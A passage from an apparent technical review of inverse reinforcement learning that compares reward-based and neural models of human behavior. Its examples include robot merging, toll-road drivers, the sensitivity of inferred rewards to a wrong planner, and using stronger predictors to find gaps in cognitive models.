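Ratliff and colleagues did not change the surroundings in either test, but their features suggest how a hybrid might behave after a change. The momentum feature applies in any room, and the two taxi features can be computed on any map, but the taxi weights come from ordinary trips, on which drivers presumably seldom double back. A driver who meets an unexpected road closure may have to return along the same road. The planning part of the model would predict this detour, but the direct part, with its fitted weights, would treat it as improbable. A lower NLL before the closure therefore does not guarantee a lower one afterwards.

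### A robot merging in front of a simulated driver

A forecast can change the behavior it is meant to predict when the system using it interacts with the person being predicted. A robot car that expects a driver to make room will start to merge, and the driver then has to respond. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) compared inferred rewards with neural predictors in this kind of human-robot interaction (HRI). The "human" was a computer program, so the researchers knew its true reward and could change it.

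The robot starts in the middle of three lanes, ahead of the simulated driver, who is in the middle or left lane. Two trucks farther ahead occupy the middle and right lanes. The robot can earn the most reward by moving left in front of the driver, who will slow down to avoid a collision. It can also merge left after the driver passes, but this takes longer.

The simulated driver plans five steps ahead, trading off progress and smooth control against getting too close to the robot, the lane edges or the side of the road. It also has access to the robot's plan, a strong assumption that lets it react to what the robot is about to do. The reward-based model uses the same features and planner as the simulated driver, and only has to infer the feature weights. The direct model is a neural network with three layers of 128 units that predicts the driver's actions from the recent movements of both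 cars and the robot's plan. The robot uses either model's predictions to choose its own plan.

The researchers first trained both models on data from the simulated driver alone on the road. With no further data, the robot using the inferred reward already merged in front of the driver. The fitted reward included a cost for being close to another car, so the planner predicted that the driver would slow down for the robot. The neural network's training data had no examples of a driver responding to another car, so its predictions hardly changed with the robot's plan, and the robot using it waited.

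Whether more data helped the network depended on where the data came from:

| Further training data | Effect on the robot that used the neural network |
|---|---|
| The robot drives past at constant speed | No improvement |
| The robot follows its current model, and the network learns from the results | No improvement |
| The same, plus examples of the best possible robot driving | Matches the inferred reward, with about ten times as much data |

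In the second row, a robot whose model predicts no cooperation never tries to merge, so it never records a driver making room, and its model never changes. Collecting the last kind of data requires knowing the best plan in advance, though recordings of people merging around each other might sometimes provide similar examples. The reward-based model needed only the first kind. A third method, which learned what the robot should do without modeling the driver, needed several orders of magnitude more data and still did worse.

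Swamy and colleagues caution that the reward-based model could have failed in the same way. If its initial weight on avoiding other cars had been zero, and the further data had shown no reaction to the robot, the robot would have waited too. The reward-based model did better partly because the researchers had included the right feature and given it a helpful starting value.

### Drivers who break the assumptions

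To make the reward-based model's assumptions false, Swamy and colleagues altered the simulated driver in eight ways:

| Driver | Change |
|---|---|
| Obstructed view | Can't see cars in its blind spots |
| Lane prediction | Swerves out of its lane if the robot turns slightly toward it |
| Myopic | Plans one step ahead instead of five |
| Uneven distance | Minds cars ahead or behind more than cars alongside |
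| Bounded controls | Can accelerate and turn only half as sharply |
| Blind-spot protective | Dislikes having a car in its blind spot |
| Panicking | Has the weaker controls, and stops if a car is close behind |
| Aggressive | Tries to stay in front of the robot |

They first trained new models on each altered driver, giving the neural network the helpful examples of good robot driving where possible. The robot with the inferred reward did better at first with every driver. Given enough data, the network caught up in most cases but never did better, even though the reward-based model was now wrong about how the driver planned or what the driver wanted.

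This result came from a prediction error. The reward-based model wrongly predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down a lot, so the robot merged in front. The error helped over the whole drive because the robot's planner only looked a few steps ahead. Suppose merging loses 3 units of reward over those steps and gains 5 later, while waiting gains nothing. With accurate predictions, the planner counts only the loss, and the robot waits. If the planner wrongly predicts that the driver will brake, it counts no loss, and the robot merges and ends up 2 units better off. The neural network could therefore predict the driver more accurately and still earn the robot less reward.

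The transfer test used models trained only on the original driver and paired the robot with altered drivers. With the myopic, panicking and bounded-control drivers, who were slower, the robot with the inferred reward earned more than before, while the network's predictions got worse because the situations no longer resembled its training data. The inferred reward also did better with the aggressive driver and the driver with an obstructed view. With the blind-spot protective and lane-prediction drivers, who behaved much like the original, both models performed as well as before.

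The robot did well because merging in front was still a good plan, and the reward-based model kept predicting behavior that made it look like one. This doesn't show that the reward stayed correct while the surroundings changed. The altered drivers had different aims, abilities or ways of planning, so the experiment deliberately broke the conditions for transfer. How much wrong predictions matter also depends heavily on the situation. In an earlier version of the task, where the robot had to make a driver ahead move out of its way, the researchers found that most wrong predictions led to the right plan.

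Swamy and colleagues measured only the reward the robot earned, so their study can't show which model gave the drivers' actions a higher likelihood. They expect that a neural predictor with enough suitable data would usually earn the robot a higher reward. The study still gives a designer with little data a reason to include some structure about what drivers want. It adds little evidence on whether inferred rewards predict real people better, since no person drove in it.

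### Tests on real changes

Tran and colleagues found little evidence on how well learned models transfer between transport networks or predict responses to actual interventions, even though cities often close roads and introduce tolls. Their search ran to 15 August 2026, and they describe their review as selective, so it may omit relevant studies. They found stronger evidence about prediction on very large networks, rewards that depend on context, incomplete recordings and the generation of daily schedules.

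Some studies come closer to a transfer test than others. Zhao and Liang held out destinations in Shanghai, but the city and its roads stayed the same. Song and colleagues (2024) inferred rewards from mobile-phone signals and tested transfer between several settings. However, the signals give only a coarse record of people's activities, and there is little evidence from actual changes in transport policy. Liu and colleagues (2025) generated daily schedules for kinds of people and circumstances missing from the training data, but their survey covered only a single day for each resident, so it can't show whether the same person would adapt to a new toll or keep to an old routine.

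Broadly trained direct predictors have had some success too. Mo and colleagues (2026) prompted language models to predict how people would travel and for what purpose. With few labeled examples, the predictions were competitive with those of models trained for the task, but the advantage shrank as labeled data grew. In work by Wang and colleagues (2025), language-model agents with a memory reproduced some of the ways people switch routes from day to day in simplified congestion experiments. Tran and colleagues class the second result as emerging evidence, because the experiments were stylized and the results depended on the version of the model. Neither study tested a detour on a real road network, but both suggest that a direct model facing new conditions may already have learned from other sources how people respond to traffic.

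A closure could provide a much better test. Researchers would fit both kinds of model to trips from before the closure and then freeze them. They would give both models the new map and the travel times measured after the closure, so that neither had to forecast congestion, and compare their NLLs on the trips that followed. Scoring the first few days separately from later weeks would help distinguish drivers who hadn't heard about the closure from drivers who knew and kept to their habits. Tran and colleagues would also test a model in unseen regions and on networks with altered connections, to check that it hadn't just memorized particular roads.

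Even if the reward-based model clearly predicted better in such a test, the inferred reward could still be wrong, because different rewards can predict the same response to a road closure. Researchers cannot check an inferred reward against a real driver's true reward, so they also run tests on simulated people whose rewards they have chosen.

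## Simulated people with known rewards: does worse prediction mean a worse reward?

Even a model that predicts behavior almost perfectly can infer the wrong reward, and a model that predicts badly can still infer the right one. Tests on simulated people can show whether the inferred reward is right. Researchers choose a reward, add a bias such as shortsightedness, record what the simulated person does, and compare the inferred reward with the one they chose.

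These simulated people are simpler than real ones. The researcher invents their biases as well as their reward, and Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite evidence that recorded human behavior differs detectably from behavior simulated with the standard planners. Simulated people also rarely learn as they go. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier attempts to model people's mistakes assumed a fixed policy. The demonstrators in *IR³* (2026) are more complex, but they are language models, not people. The researchers know the reward models used to train them, which lets them compare the recovered reward with the original.

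### Four kinds of driver on a toll road

Suppose a toll road saves commuters six minutes over a free road. Each minute of driving lowers their reward by 0.4 units and each dollar spent lowers it by 0.8, so a minute is worth 50 cents. At a toll of $2, the toll road's reward is higher than the free road's by 6 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.8, and a soft planner takes the toll road 69% of the time. At $4, its reward is lower by 0.8, and the planner takes it 31% of the time. A researcher records many choices at both tolls and fits a logit with one weight for minutes and one for dollars.

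If the simulated drivers make a fresh choice each morning, the researcher recovers both reward weights correctly. The reward-based model's negative log-likelihood is 0.62 nats per choice, which equals the entropy of the choices, so no direct model can do better.

A model can fit behavior perfectly and still recover the wrong reward. Now suppose that each dollar spent lowers drivers' reward by 1.6, but they think tolls are half the actual amount because the money leaves their accounts automatically. They use the toll road as often as before, so the fit is still perfect. The researcher again concludes that a minute is worth 50 cents, when it is worth 25. A navigation system that acted on this would send drivers onto the $2 toll road, and each driver would lose 0.8 in their own reward.

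**A model can fit poorly and still recover the right reward.** These drivers see tolls correctly, but on 90% of mornings they repeat yesterday's choice without thinking, and on the rest they choose afresh. The long-run shares are still 69% and 31%, so the researcher recovers the right trade-off between time and money. But a direct model that is given yesterday's choice has an NLL of 0.17 and, over 20 commutes, makes the recorded choices more than 7,000 times as probable as the logit does.

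**Poor fit and wrong reward.** The same habitual drivers have always faced a $2 toll, which rises overnight to $4. Only 10% of them reconsider their route on the first morning, so the toll road's share drops to 65% instead of the 31% it would reach if everyone reconsidered. The researcher compares the last morning at $2 with the first at $4, assumes that everyone weighed the new toll, and infers that drivers hardly mind paying and value a minute at $1.88.

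| Drivers | NLL, fitted weights | NLL, true weights | NLL, direct model | Inferred value of a minute | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose afresh | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Underestimate tolls | 0.62 | 1.09 | 0.62 | $0.50 | $0.25 |
| Repeat choices, steady tolls | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.17 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Repeat choices, toll just doubled | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.19 | $1.88 | $0.50 |

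The likelihood gap is almost the same for habitual drivers with steady tolls (0.45 nats) and those whose toll has just doubled (0.44), but only the second group's fitted reward is wrong. The NLL column for the true weights does separate right rewards from wrong ones. The reward is wrong whenever the true weights fit worse than the fitted ones, but only someone who already knows the true weights can check this.

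### Measuring how wrong a reward is

Comparing the value of a minute works when the reward has two weights. When it has more, researchers need a general measure of error, and existing measures can give conflicting results.

The simplest measure is the distance between the two lists of weights. The true weights for the drivers who see tolls correctly are −0.4 and −0.8. An estimate of −4 and −8 ranks every pair of routes correctly but is 8.0 away from the true weights. An estimate of +0.04 and +0.08 is only 1.0 away, even though it ranks every pair backwards and would make a navigation system seek out delays and tolls. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) rejects plain distance for this reason.

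A second measure is the loss from acting on the inferred reward. The researcher uses the inferred reward to make a plan, then scores the plan by the true reward. This is closer to what a user cares about, but the result depends on which choices the test includes. Under the weights inferred just after the toll increase, the toll road is the better choice at either price. That is correct at $2, where the loss is zero, but at $4 the loss is 0.8. A researcher who tested only $2 tolls would think the inferred reward was perfect. Skalse and colleagues add that such tests take a lot of resources and make it hard to tell a bad reward from a bad planner.

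Their own measure, a STARC distance, first removes the changes that never affect the ranking of policies, such as potential shaping. It then scales both rewards to the same size and compares what is left. The version used below runs from 0 to 1, and the tenfold estimate would score 0 and the reversed one 1. A small distance also limits how much true reward can be lost by optimizing the inferred reward instead. But the calculation uses a particular map and discount, so a small distance in one city does not guarantee a small distance in another.

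### How much a slightly wrong planner can matter

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how wrong the inferred reward can be when the assumed planner is nearly right. They measured the planner's error by its KL divergence from the person's action probabilities, and the reward's error by the squared distance between the inferred and true reward weights.

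They show that when actions are continuous, no divergence is small enough to guarantee an accurate inferred reward. For any dataset and any assumed planner, they can construct a person whose divergence from the planner is arbitrarily small, but whose inferred reward has more than half the largest possible squared error. Under the true reward only, this person has a narrow spike of extra probability around each recorded action. A spike that holds 0.1% of the probability at a density a billion times the planner's adds only about 0.02 nats of divergence, but it completely changes which reward is most likely given the recorded actions.

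Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the construction is contrived. A person with that spike would act inside it about once in a thousand tries, so a dataset containing only such actions would almost never arise.

Their good news is a bound that holds under a condition called strong log-concavity. If we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward weights, the curve must bend downward everywhere, by at least some amount c. Then

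expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence at the true reward

The condition roughly means that if raising a weight makes an action less appealing, raising it further can't make the action more appealing again. Ordinary choices often satisfy this, but Hong and colleagues give a simple exception on a 3 × 3 grid, where moving up from the center is best if the weight is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

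Held-out data can't supply the divergence in this bound. They show how far the model is from behavior with the *fitted* reward, while the bound needs the divergence with the *true* one. With unlimited data, the same condition gives a sharper bound that contains both:

squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × (divergence with the true reward − divergence with the fitted reward)

Misfit that is equal under every reward cancels out. For the habitual drivers with steady tolls, the divergence is 0.45 nats under both the fitted and the true reward, so the bound is zero. For the drivers who underestimate tolls, the divergence is zero under the fitted reward but 0.47 nats under the true one. A false assumption damages the inferred reward when the fit can partly compensate for it by changing the weights.

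Hong and colleagues also derived limits on the divergence that particular biases can cause, but these are too loose to be useful. In their test environment, with five actions, a top reward of 3 and a discount of 0.98, the limit for a person who discounts at 0.97 is 500 nats per decision. A model that guessed uniformly among the five actions would be off by at most 1.61 nats.

Their experiments are more informative. In three small gridworlds, a simulated person heads for a goal worth 3 or settles for a nearer waypoint worth 1, and 30% of moves go astray. The researchers inferred the goal's value from 64 candidates between 1 and 4. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of going astray, and others discounted the future too steeply. In every gridworld, small divergences came with small reward errors, and the reward error grew less than proportionally as the divergence increased. The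 researchers found a similar pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. There they inferred the pad's position, and the simulated pilots misjudged their engines or hadn't finished learning to fly.

Ten real people also played Lunar Lander, and they tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a clone on these flights and treated it as the true person. They then inferred the pad position by assuming a planner that mixed this clone with a near-optimal pilot. The error in the inferred position shrank as the clone's share grew. This result is encouraging, but the experiment partly guarantees it, because a planner made entirely of the clone matches the simulated person exactly. Each of these tests also had only one unknown number, so the fit had few ways to compensate for a false assumption.

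### Which wrong planners leave the reward usable

Skalse and Abate let the reward take any value at every step. They also assume unlimited data and a fitted model that reproduces the person's policy exactly. Every wrong reward in their results therefore comes with a perfect fit, like the one for drivers who underestimate tolls. They ask whether the inferred reward still identifies the best policies, and whether it still ranks all policies correctly:

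| Assumed planner | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Action-based model, exp(βQ\*) | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Only a wrong amount of randomness |
| Soft Bellman planner | A wrong amount of randomness, and some others with no simple description | Only a wrong amount of randomness |
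| Perfect optimizer | None | None; the ranking is uncertain even if the person is optimal |

The action-based model, which the taxi studies also used, is the most robust. It is the same as the logit model for the toll drivers, because they make a single choice. When the toll stays at $4, the habitual drivers take the better road 69% of the time and the inferred reward is sound. Just after the toll doubles, 65% of them take the worse road, and the researcher misidentifies the best route. However, a researcher can't check whether people usually take the best action without already knowing the reward.

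Assuming the wrong amount of randomness does no harm because it only rescales the reward, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes. A minute is still worth 50 cents. Confusing the two noisy planners is more serious. In the earlier example of three equally good routes, two of which share their first road, 50% of people who follow the action-based model take the separate route and 25% take each of the other two. A researcher who assumes the soft Bellman planner would conclude that the separate route was better by 0.69.

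With any of the standard planners, a wrong discount or a wrong belief about where actions lead can make the inferred reward wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that however close the assumed discount is to the true one, the STARC distance between the inferred and true rewards can reach about 0.5, which is a very large error. In 2022, Skalse and Abate had presumed that a nearly correct discount would give a nearly correct reward.

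This can happen with potential shaping, which cancels out only for a planner whose discount matches the one used to build it. Suppose the shaping was built for a discount of 0.99 and has a potential of 1,000 at one place. For a planner with a discount of 0.989, it leaves a bonus of 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 on each visit to that place, which outweighs a real preference of 0.8.

Skalse and Abate also prove that a small error in the observed action probabilities can produce a large error in the reward. This is easiest to see when people are nearly indifferent. If two routes differ by two minutes, drivers who lose 0.01 units of reward per minute of travel choose the faster one 50.5% of the time, while drivers who gain 0.01 per minute choose it 49.5% of the time. The two groups have opposite preferences, but the KL divergence between their choice probabilities is only 0.0002 nats.

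These worst cases don't contradict the stable gridworld results, because a reward with one unknown number can't include a potential of 1,000. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of the failures, as long as the true reward is still allowed. But they object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which rarely exists in practice, and don't establish how often log-concavity holds. When the reward is flexible and the discount is uncertain, even a perfect fit to behavior guarantees very little about the inferred reward.

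### Learning the planner from data

One remedy for the damage a wrong planner does is to model people's biases explicitly. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that wrongly assuming noisy rationality hurt reward inference far more than the biases themselves did. For example, a shortsighted person who can't see a distant reward walks to a nearby one. If we assumed noisy rationality, we would infer that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one, but we wouldn't infer this if we modeled the shortsightedness.

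We usually don't know which biases a person has, so Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn them with a neural network that takes a map and a reward and outputs a policy. They simulated 12 kinds of people in 14 × 14 mazes with seven rewarded squares. Some were optimal, some shortsighted, some tempted by nearby rewards, and some over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each kind also had a noisy version. They then measured how much of the possible reward an optimal planner earned when it acted on the inferred reward.

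Averaged over the 12 kinds, rewards inferred using a network trained to imitate an optimal planner earned 67.0% of the maximum. Using a network trained to imitate a noisily rational planner raised this to 79.7%. A network that first learned from 7,000 examples with known rewards reached 89.5%. A network that started out as an optimal planner and then adapted to the data reached 86.4% without any known rewards.

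Shah and colleagues also measured how well each method predicted actions in new mazes, with the same rewards but different walls. For the optimal demonstrator, the ranking by prediction was the reverse of the ranking by reward:

| Method | Actions predicted correctly | Possible reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Network and reward learned together from scratch | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Network first trained on known rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% |
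| Exact planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |

The method that learned everything from scratch could produce any combination of planner and reward that predicted well, a freedom Armstrong and Mindermann warned about. Its rewards earned 2.6% for each of the 12 kinds of people, so the inferred reward probably depended little on which kind of person the researchers were watching. The method still predicted best after the walls moved, so even accurate prediction in a changed environment doesn't show that the inferred reward is correct.

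The exact planner's low accuracy overstates how poorly it predicts, because ties between equally good moves lower its score, as they did for the chess engines. The study doesn't report likelihoods.

Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning the biases is smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with an approximate network. Their results support this for the six noiseless demonstrators, where the exact planner always beat the network trained on known rewards. With noisy demonstrators, the exact planner did worse than the network in five of six cases. For the plain noisy demonstrator, it earned 8.7%, compared with 91.4% for the network.

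### A better planner for real people

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, November 2026) shows how much prediction can improve while the inferred reward changes relatively little. The study compared standard adversarial IRL with a version whose planner mixes several depths of foresight, in proportions that depend on the situation. It used recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated street and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway.

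| Model | NLL per action, street | NLL per action, highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 15.67 | 4.42 |
| Adversarial IRL with varying foresight | 1.58 | 1.51 |
| Behavior cloning | 0.95 | 0.62 |

On the street task, the new planner lowered the NLL by 14 nats per action. The rewards from the two methods had an average correlation of about 0.75, slightly below the 0.80 to 0.85 between repeated runs of the same method. On the highway task, the correlation was 0.86, as high as between repeated runs. Most of the standard method's high loss therefore came from its planner, not from a very different reward.

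Even the improved model predicts poorly by this measure. A uniform guess among the five actions would score 1.61. The model's top choice was right 64.7% of the time on the street task, so the model must have been badly overconfident when it was wrong, much like Google's sparse reward.

The participants' true rewards are unknown, so the correlation shows only that the two methods agree. Two methods that share a false assumption can agree on the wrong reward. For example, any two logit models would wrongly estimate that the drivers who underestimate tolls value a minute at 50 cents. The correlation is also computed without removing shaping, which can make equivalent rewards look different.

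## Using the better predictor to find what the reward model misses

A direct model that predicts people better can also show where the reward-based model goes wrong. The likelihood gap is an average over many decisions, and often a minority of them produce most of it. If those decisions have something in common, the researcher has a candidate for what the reward-based model lacks. The procedure has five steps:

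1. Fit both models to the same training trips.
2. On a second set of trips, take the log probability that the direct model gave each choice and subtract the log probability that the reward-based model gave it.
3. Sort the decisions by this difference and look for a pattern among the largest.
4. Add one candidate cause to the reward-based model and fit it to the training trips again.
5. Measure how much of the gap closes on a third set of trips, which nobody has inspected.

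The third set is necessary because anyone who studies a few hundred surprising decisions will find a pattern, whether or not it is real.

### Ten decisions and two familiar roads

Here are ten invented decisions, each at a junction with two exits. The table gives the probability that each model assigned to the exit the driver took:

| Road taken | Reward-based model | Direct model | Difference (nats) |
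|---|---|---|---|
| Mill Lane | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Station Road | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Mill Lane | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Station Road | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Market Street | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Ring road | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| Highway | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Dead end | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Highway | 0.90 | 0.88 | −0.02 |
| Bridge | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.09 |

The differences add up to 4.52 nats, and Mill Lane and Station Road account for 4.31 of them. Suppose the drivers who took these two roads use them most days. The researcher might then add a bonus for roads a driver knows well. If the fitted bonus is 1.5, it multiplies the odds of taking a familiar road by about 4.5, so the probability in the top row rises from 0.20 to 0.53. If there are no familiar roads at the other junctions, this one extra weight reduces the total gap by 76%, to 1.10 nats.

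The reward-based model's worst prediction was for the dead end, where its loss was 3.00 nats. The direct model did just as badly there, so the driver probably took a wrong turn that neither model could have predicted. A researcher who ranked decisions by the reward-based model's loss alone would have examined this one first.

### Taking information away from the direct model

The bonus doesn't explain why drivers prefer the two roads. Perhaps the roads have an advantage for everyone that the map leaves out, such as easy parking. Perhaps certain drivers have a lasting taste for them, or drivers simply repeat what they did on their last few trips. The researcher can separate these explanations by training several versions of the direct model with different inputs. In the ten decisions, the average NLL is 1.03 for the reward-based model and 0.58 for the full direct model. Ideally, the versions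 would score as follows:

| Inputs to the direct model | Unrecorded road feature | Lasting personal taste | Repetition of recent choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current road and destination | 0.58 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| The same, plus the driver's identity | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.03 |
| The same, plus recent trips | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

If the direct model still predicts better when given only the current road and destination, the reward probably lacks a road feature, or the planner is wrong. If it predicts better only when given the driver's identity, the reward-based model needs separate weights for different drivers. If it predicts better only when given recent trips, the reward-based model needs memory, which a new road feature can't provide.

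Real results will be less tidy, because several causes usually operate at once. The order of the rows also matters, because recent trips reveal who is driving. Adding them before the driver's identity would make a lasting preference look like memory. Drivers who take the same road every day without thinking would still fall in the middle column. As in the earlier commuter example, only a change in the surroundings can distinguish them from drivers who like the road.

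### Fifteen million moral dilemmas

In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) developed this kind of analysis for large datasets. They call it scientific regret minimization because it targets errors that a better model could have avoided. Their data come from the Moral Machine, a website that asked people whom a driverless car should kill when it can't spare everyone. They used 15,226,477 choices between two groups of pedestrians.

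They start with a reward-based model of a single decision. Each type of character, such as a girl, a doctor or a dog, has a value, and the values on each side add up. A side loses value if saving it requires the car to swerve or if its pedestrians are crossing illegally. A logistic function turns the difference between the two sides into a probability. This model has 22 weights, while the neural network they compared it with has over 3,000.

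Agrawal and colleagues compare the model with the network because the largest differences between a model and raw data are often noise. Let f be the true share of people who would make a choice, y the recorded share and g the model's prediction. Then

E[(y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + noise variance

With more distinct dilemmas, the most extreme noise gets larger and fills the top of the ranking. Replacing y with the network's prediction removes this noise but introduces the network's own errors. The replacement helps once those errors are small enough, and the researchers assumed they were when the network began to predict better than the choice model.

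One dilemma shows the problem with raw data. A car is heading for four people, and it can swerve into a dog and three cats. According to the data, 99.4% of 649 respondents let the car kill the people. The choice model predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. In 44 similar dilemmas, the share was between 11.3% and 25.5%, so both models were probably right. (Chance can't turn a true share of 17% into 99.4% of 649 independent answers, so something probably went wrong with the recording.)

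The largest differences from the network were more useful. They involved a person crossing illegally and an animal crossing legally, where sparing the person meant swerving. In one case the choice model predicted that 70% would sacrifice the person, while the network predicted 27% and the data showed 30%. The model had added up the penalties for swerving and for illegal crossing, and together they outweighed the difference in value between a human and an animal. The researchers added a principle that favors humans whenever the choice is between humans and animals. They went on to add others over four rounds:

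| Model | Accuracy | NLL per choice |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 75.6% | 0.526 |
| Plus six principles, such as humans over animals and young over old | 76.0% | 0.511 |
| Plus finer groups, such as doctors and pregnant women | 76.4% | 0.510 |
| Plus combinations of two conditions | 76.4% | 0.502 |
| Plus combinations of three conditions | 76.8% | 0.500 |
| Neural network | 76.8% | 0.500 |

(The paper reports a normalized Akaike information criterion, or AIC, which is twice the NLL plus twice the number of fitted parameters. The NLLs here are half of it, on the assumption that the normalization is per choice. With so much data the parameters add almost nothing.)

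The six principles closed more than half of the gap, and the full set closed all of it to three decimal places. Matching the network doesn't prove that the model is complete.

Agrawal and colleagues also tested three of the discovered effects in preregistered experiments with new participants. For example, the analysis suggested that people don't give criminals the protection they give other humans. Participants choosing between a human and a dog saved criminals 11% to 28% less often than other people, and all 18 comparisons were statistically significant. The researchers also predicted that people would excuse children for crossing illegally, but less so if an adult was with them. Three of the four differences they expected were significant. These experiments are better evidence than the closed gap, because nobody could have fitted the model to their results.

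### A planner that forgot to defend

Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023), in *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, applied the method to the four-in-a-row planner described earlier. Their data came from a phone app on which 1.2 million people played 10,874,547 games against a computer. They set aside 5% of the games for testing and trained 25 networks of increasing size, stopping when larger ones no longer predicted better.

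The best network had a test NLL of 1.87 per move and matched 41.7% of moves, compared with 2.17 and 34.9% for the planner. The network's only input was the current board, so its lead of 0.30 nats can't come from remembering earlier moves or knowing who was playing. The researchers had tested and tuned this planner extensively in earlier work, so a gap this large was not obvious in advance.

Most positions after the opening occurred only once in the data. Kuperwajs and colleagues therefore ranked positions by the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, which takes every possible move into account. Suppose the network gives two moves 60% and 40%, and the planner gives them 40% and 60%. The difference in log probability is 0.41 if the player chooses the first move and −0.41 if they choose the second, while the divergence is 0.08 either way. But a position also ranks high if the network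 is wrong. Scoring the revised planner on people's moves guards against this.

The researchers inspected the top positions by hand and made three changes, each on top of the last:

| Change to the planner | Reason | Result on test moves |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for opening in a corner | Users often open in a corner, especially the upper left, with no strategic reason | Very small gain |
| Weight on the opponent's immediate threats | The planner overlooked losses that people noticed | Total gain of 0.031 nats over the original |
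| Weight on lines at the edge with no room for a fourth piece | Users seemed to build or block these useless lines | No further gain |

The threat weight corrected a fault in the search. A purely defensive move creates no promising lines, so the planner often dropped a block as low-scoring before looking far enough ahead to see the loss it would prevent. The new weight keeps the block in the search. Kuperwajs and colleagues added the weight to the planner's estimate of who is winning and did not change the objective. A researcher who had inferred a reward with the original planner might instead have concluded that people enjoy blocking.

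The change for useless lines corrected the positions that prompted it but apparently made others worse, so a researcher has to score a new term on every decision, including those where people had the same option and rejected it.

About nine tenths of the gap remained. The researchers noticed other patterns they hadn't modeled, such as a tendency to keep playing near existing pieces when a game began away from the center. The method can therefore find a real fault in a well-tested planner, but a few sensible additions may leave most of a gap unexplained.

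### Completeness

A gap of 0.30 nats could be most of what a model might have explained or a small part of it. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, put such gaps on a common scale:

completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − best achievable error)

A theory that does no better than a naive guess scores 0%, and one that captures everything predictable from the available inputs scores 100%.

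Their main example uses 8,906 answers from 179 students about how much certain money they would accept in place of a lottery. The naive rule predicts the lottery's average payout and has a mean squared error of 103.81. Cumulative prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and value gains and losses differently, has an error of 67.38. For the best achievable error, the researchers used a table of the average answer to each of the 50 lotteries, whose error on new answers was 65.58. The theory's completeness is

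(103.81 − 67.38) / (103.81 − 65.58) = 36.43 / 38.23 = 95%

Most of its error of 67.38 comes from students who gave different answers to the same lottery. Expected utility theory, which leaves probabilities undistorted, is only 11% complete.

The same formula works with NLL. In the moral dilemmas, a coin flip scores 0.693 nats. Against that baseline, the starting model was already about 86% complete relative to the network. The network may fall short of the best achievable prediction, in which case the model's true completeness would be lower.

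Completeness also depends on the inputs. When Fudenberg and colleagues sorted the students into three groups by their answers to a few lotteries, the table's error fell to 55.45. Prospect theory, fitted separately to each group, was still about 96% complete. The original 95% could not have shown that differences between people mattered, because neither prospect theory nor the table had accounted for them.

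The researchers used the same idea to find out how much history matters when people try to imitate a fair coin. They predicted the eighth flip from the previous seven. A table that used only the last four flips captured 36% of the achievable improvement, and one that used only the number of heads captured 59%. The two theories they tested captured 10% and 14%, so both missed regularities that can be found even by counting heads.

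A completeness score applies only to the dataset on which it was measured. A model of how people reason about an opponent's move was 68% complete on one set of games and 97% complete on another, where one move was clearly better against a random opponent.

### Centaur as a ready-made reference

Training a strong network usually takes far more data than a typical psychology experiment provides. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this problem in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They wrote out 160 experiments as text, with over 60,000 participants and 10 million choices, and trained the language model Llama 3.1 70B further on those choices. They called the resulting model Centaur.

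On participants missing from the training data, Centaur's average NLL was 0.44 per response, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for a set of established cognitive models. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment. It also beat them when the researchers changed the story around a task (0.51 against 0.61) and when they added a third option to a two-option gambling task (0.42 against 0.98).

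Part of this lead comes from a difference in inputs. Each cognitive model used one set of parameters for all participants, while Centaur's input included all of the participant's earlier choices, so it could pick up that person's style. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that researchers normally fit cognitive models to each individual, so this test puts those models at a disadvantage.

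Binz and colleagues then used Centaur to improve a model of how people choose between two products, each rated by four experts of known reliability. A reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, had proposed that people count the positive ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. This rule had an AIC of 181.7, against 72.5 for Centaur (lower is better). The researchers looked at the ten responses where the log probabilities from the rule and Centaur differed most, and found that people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert approved of it.

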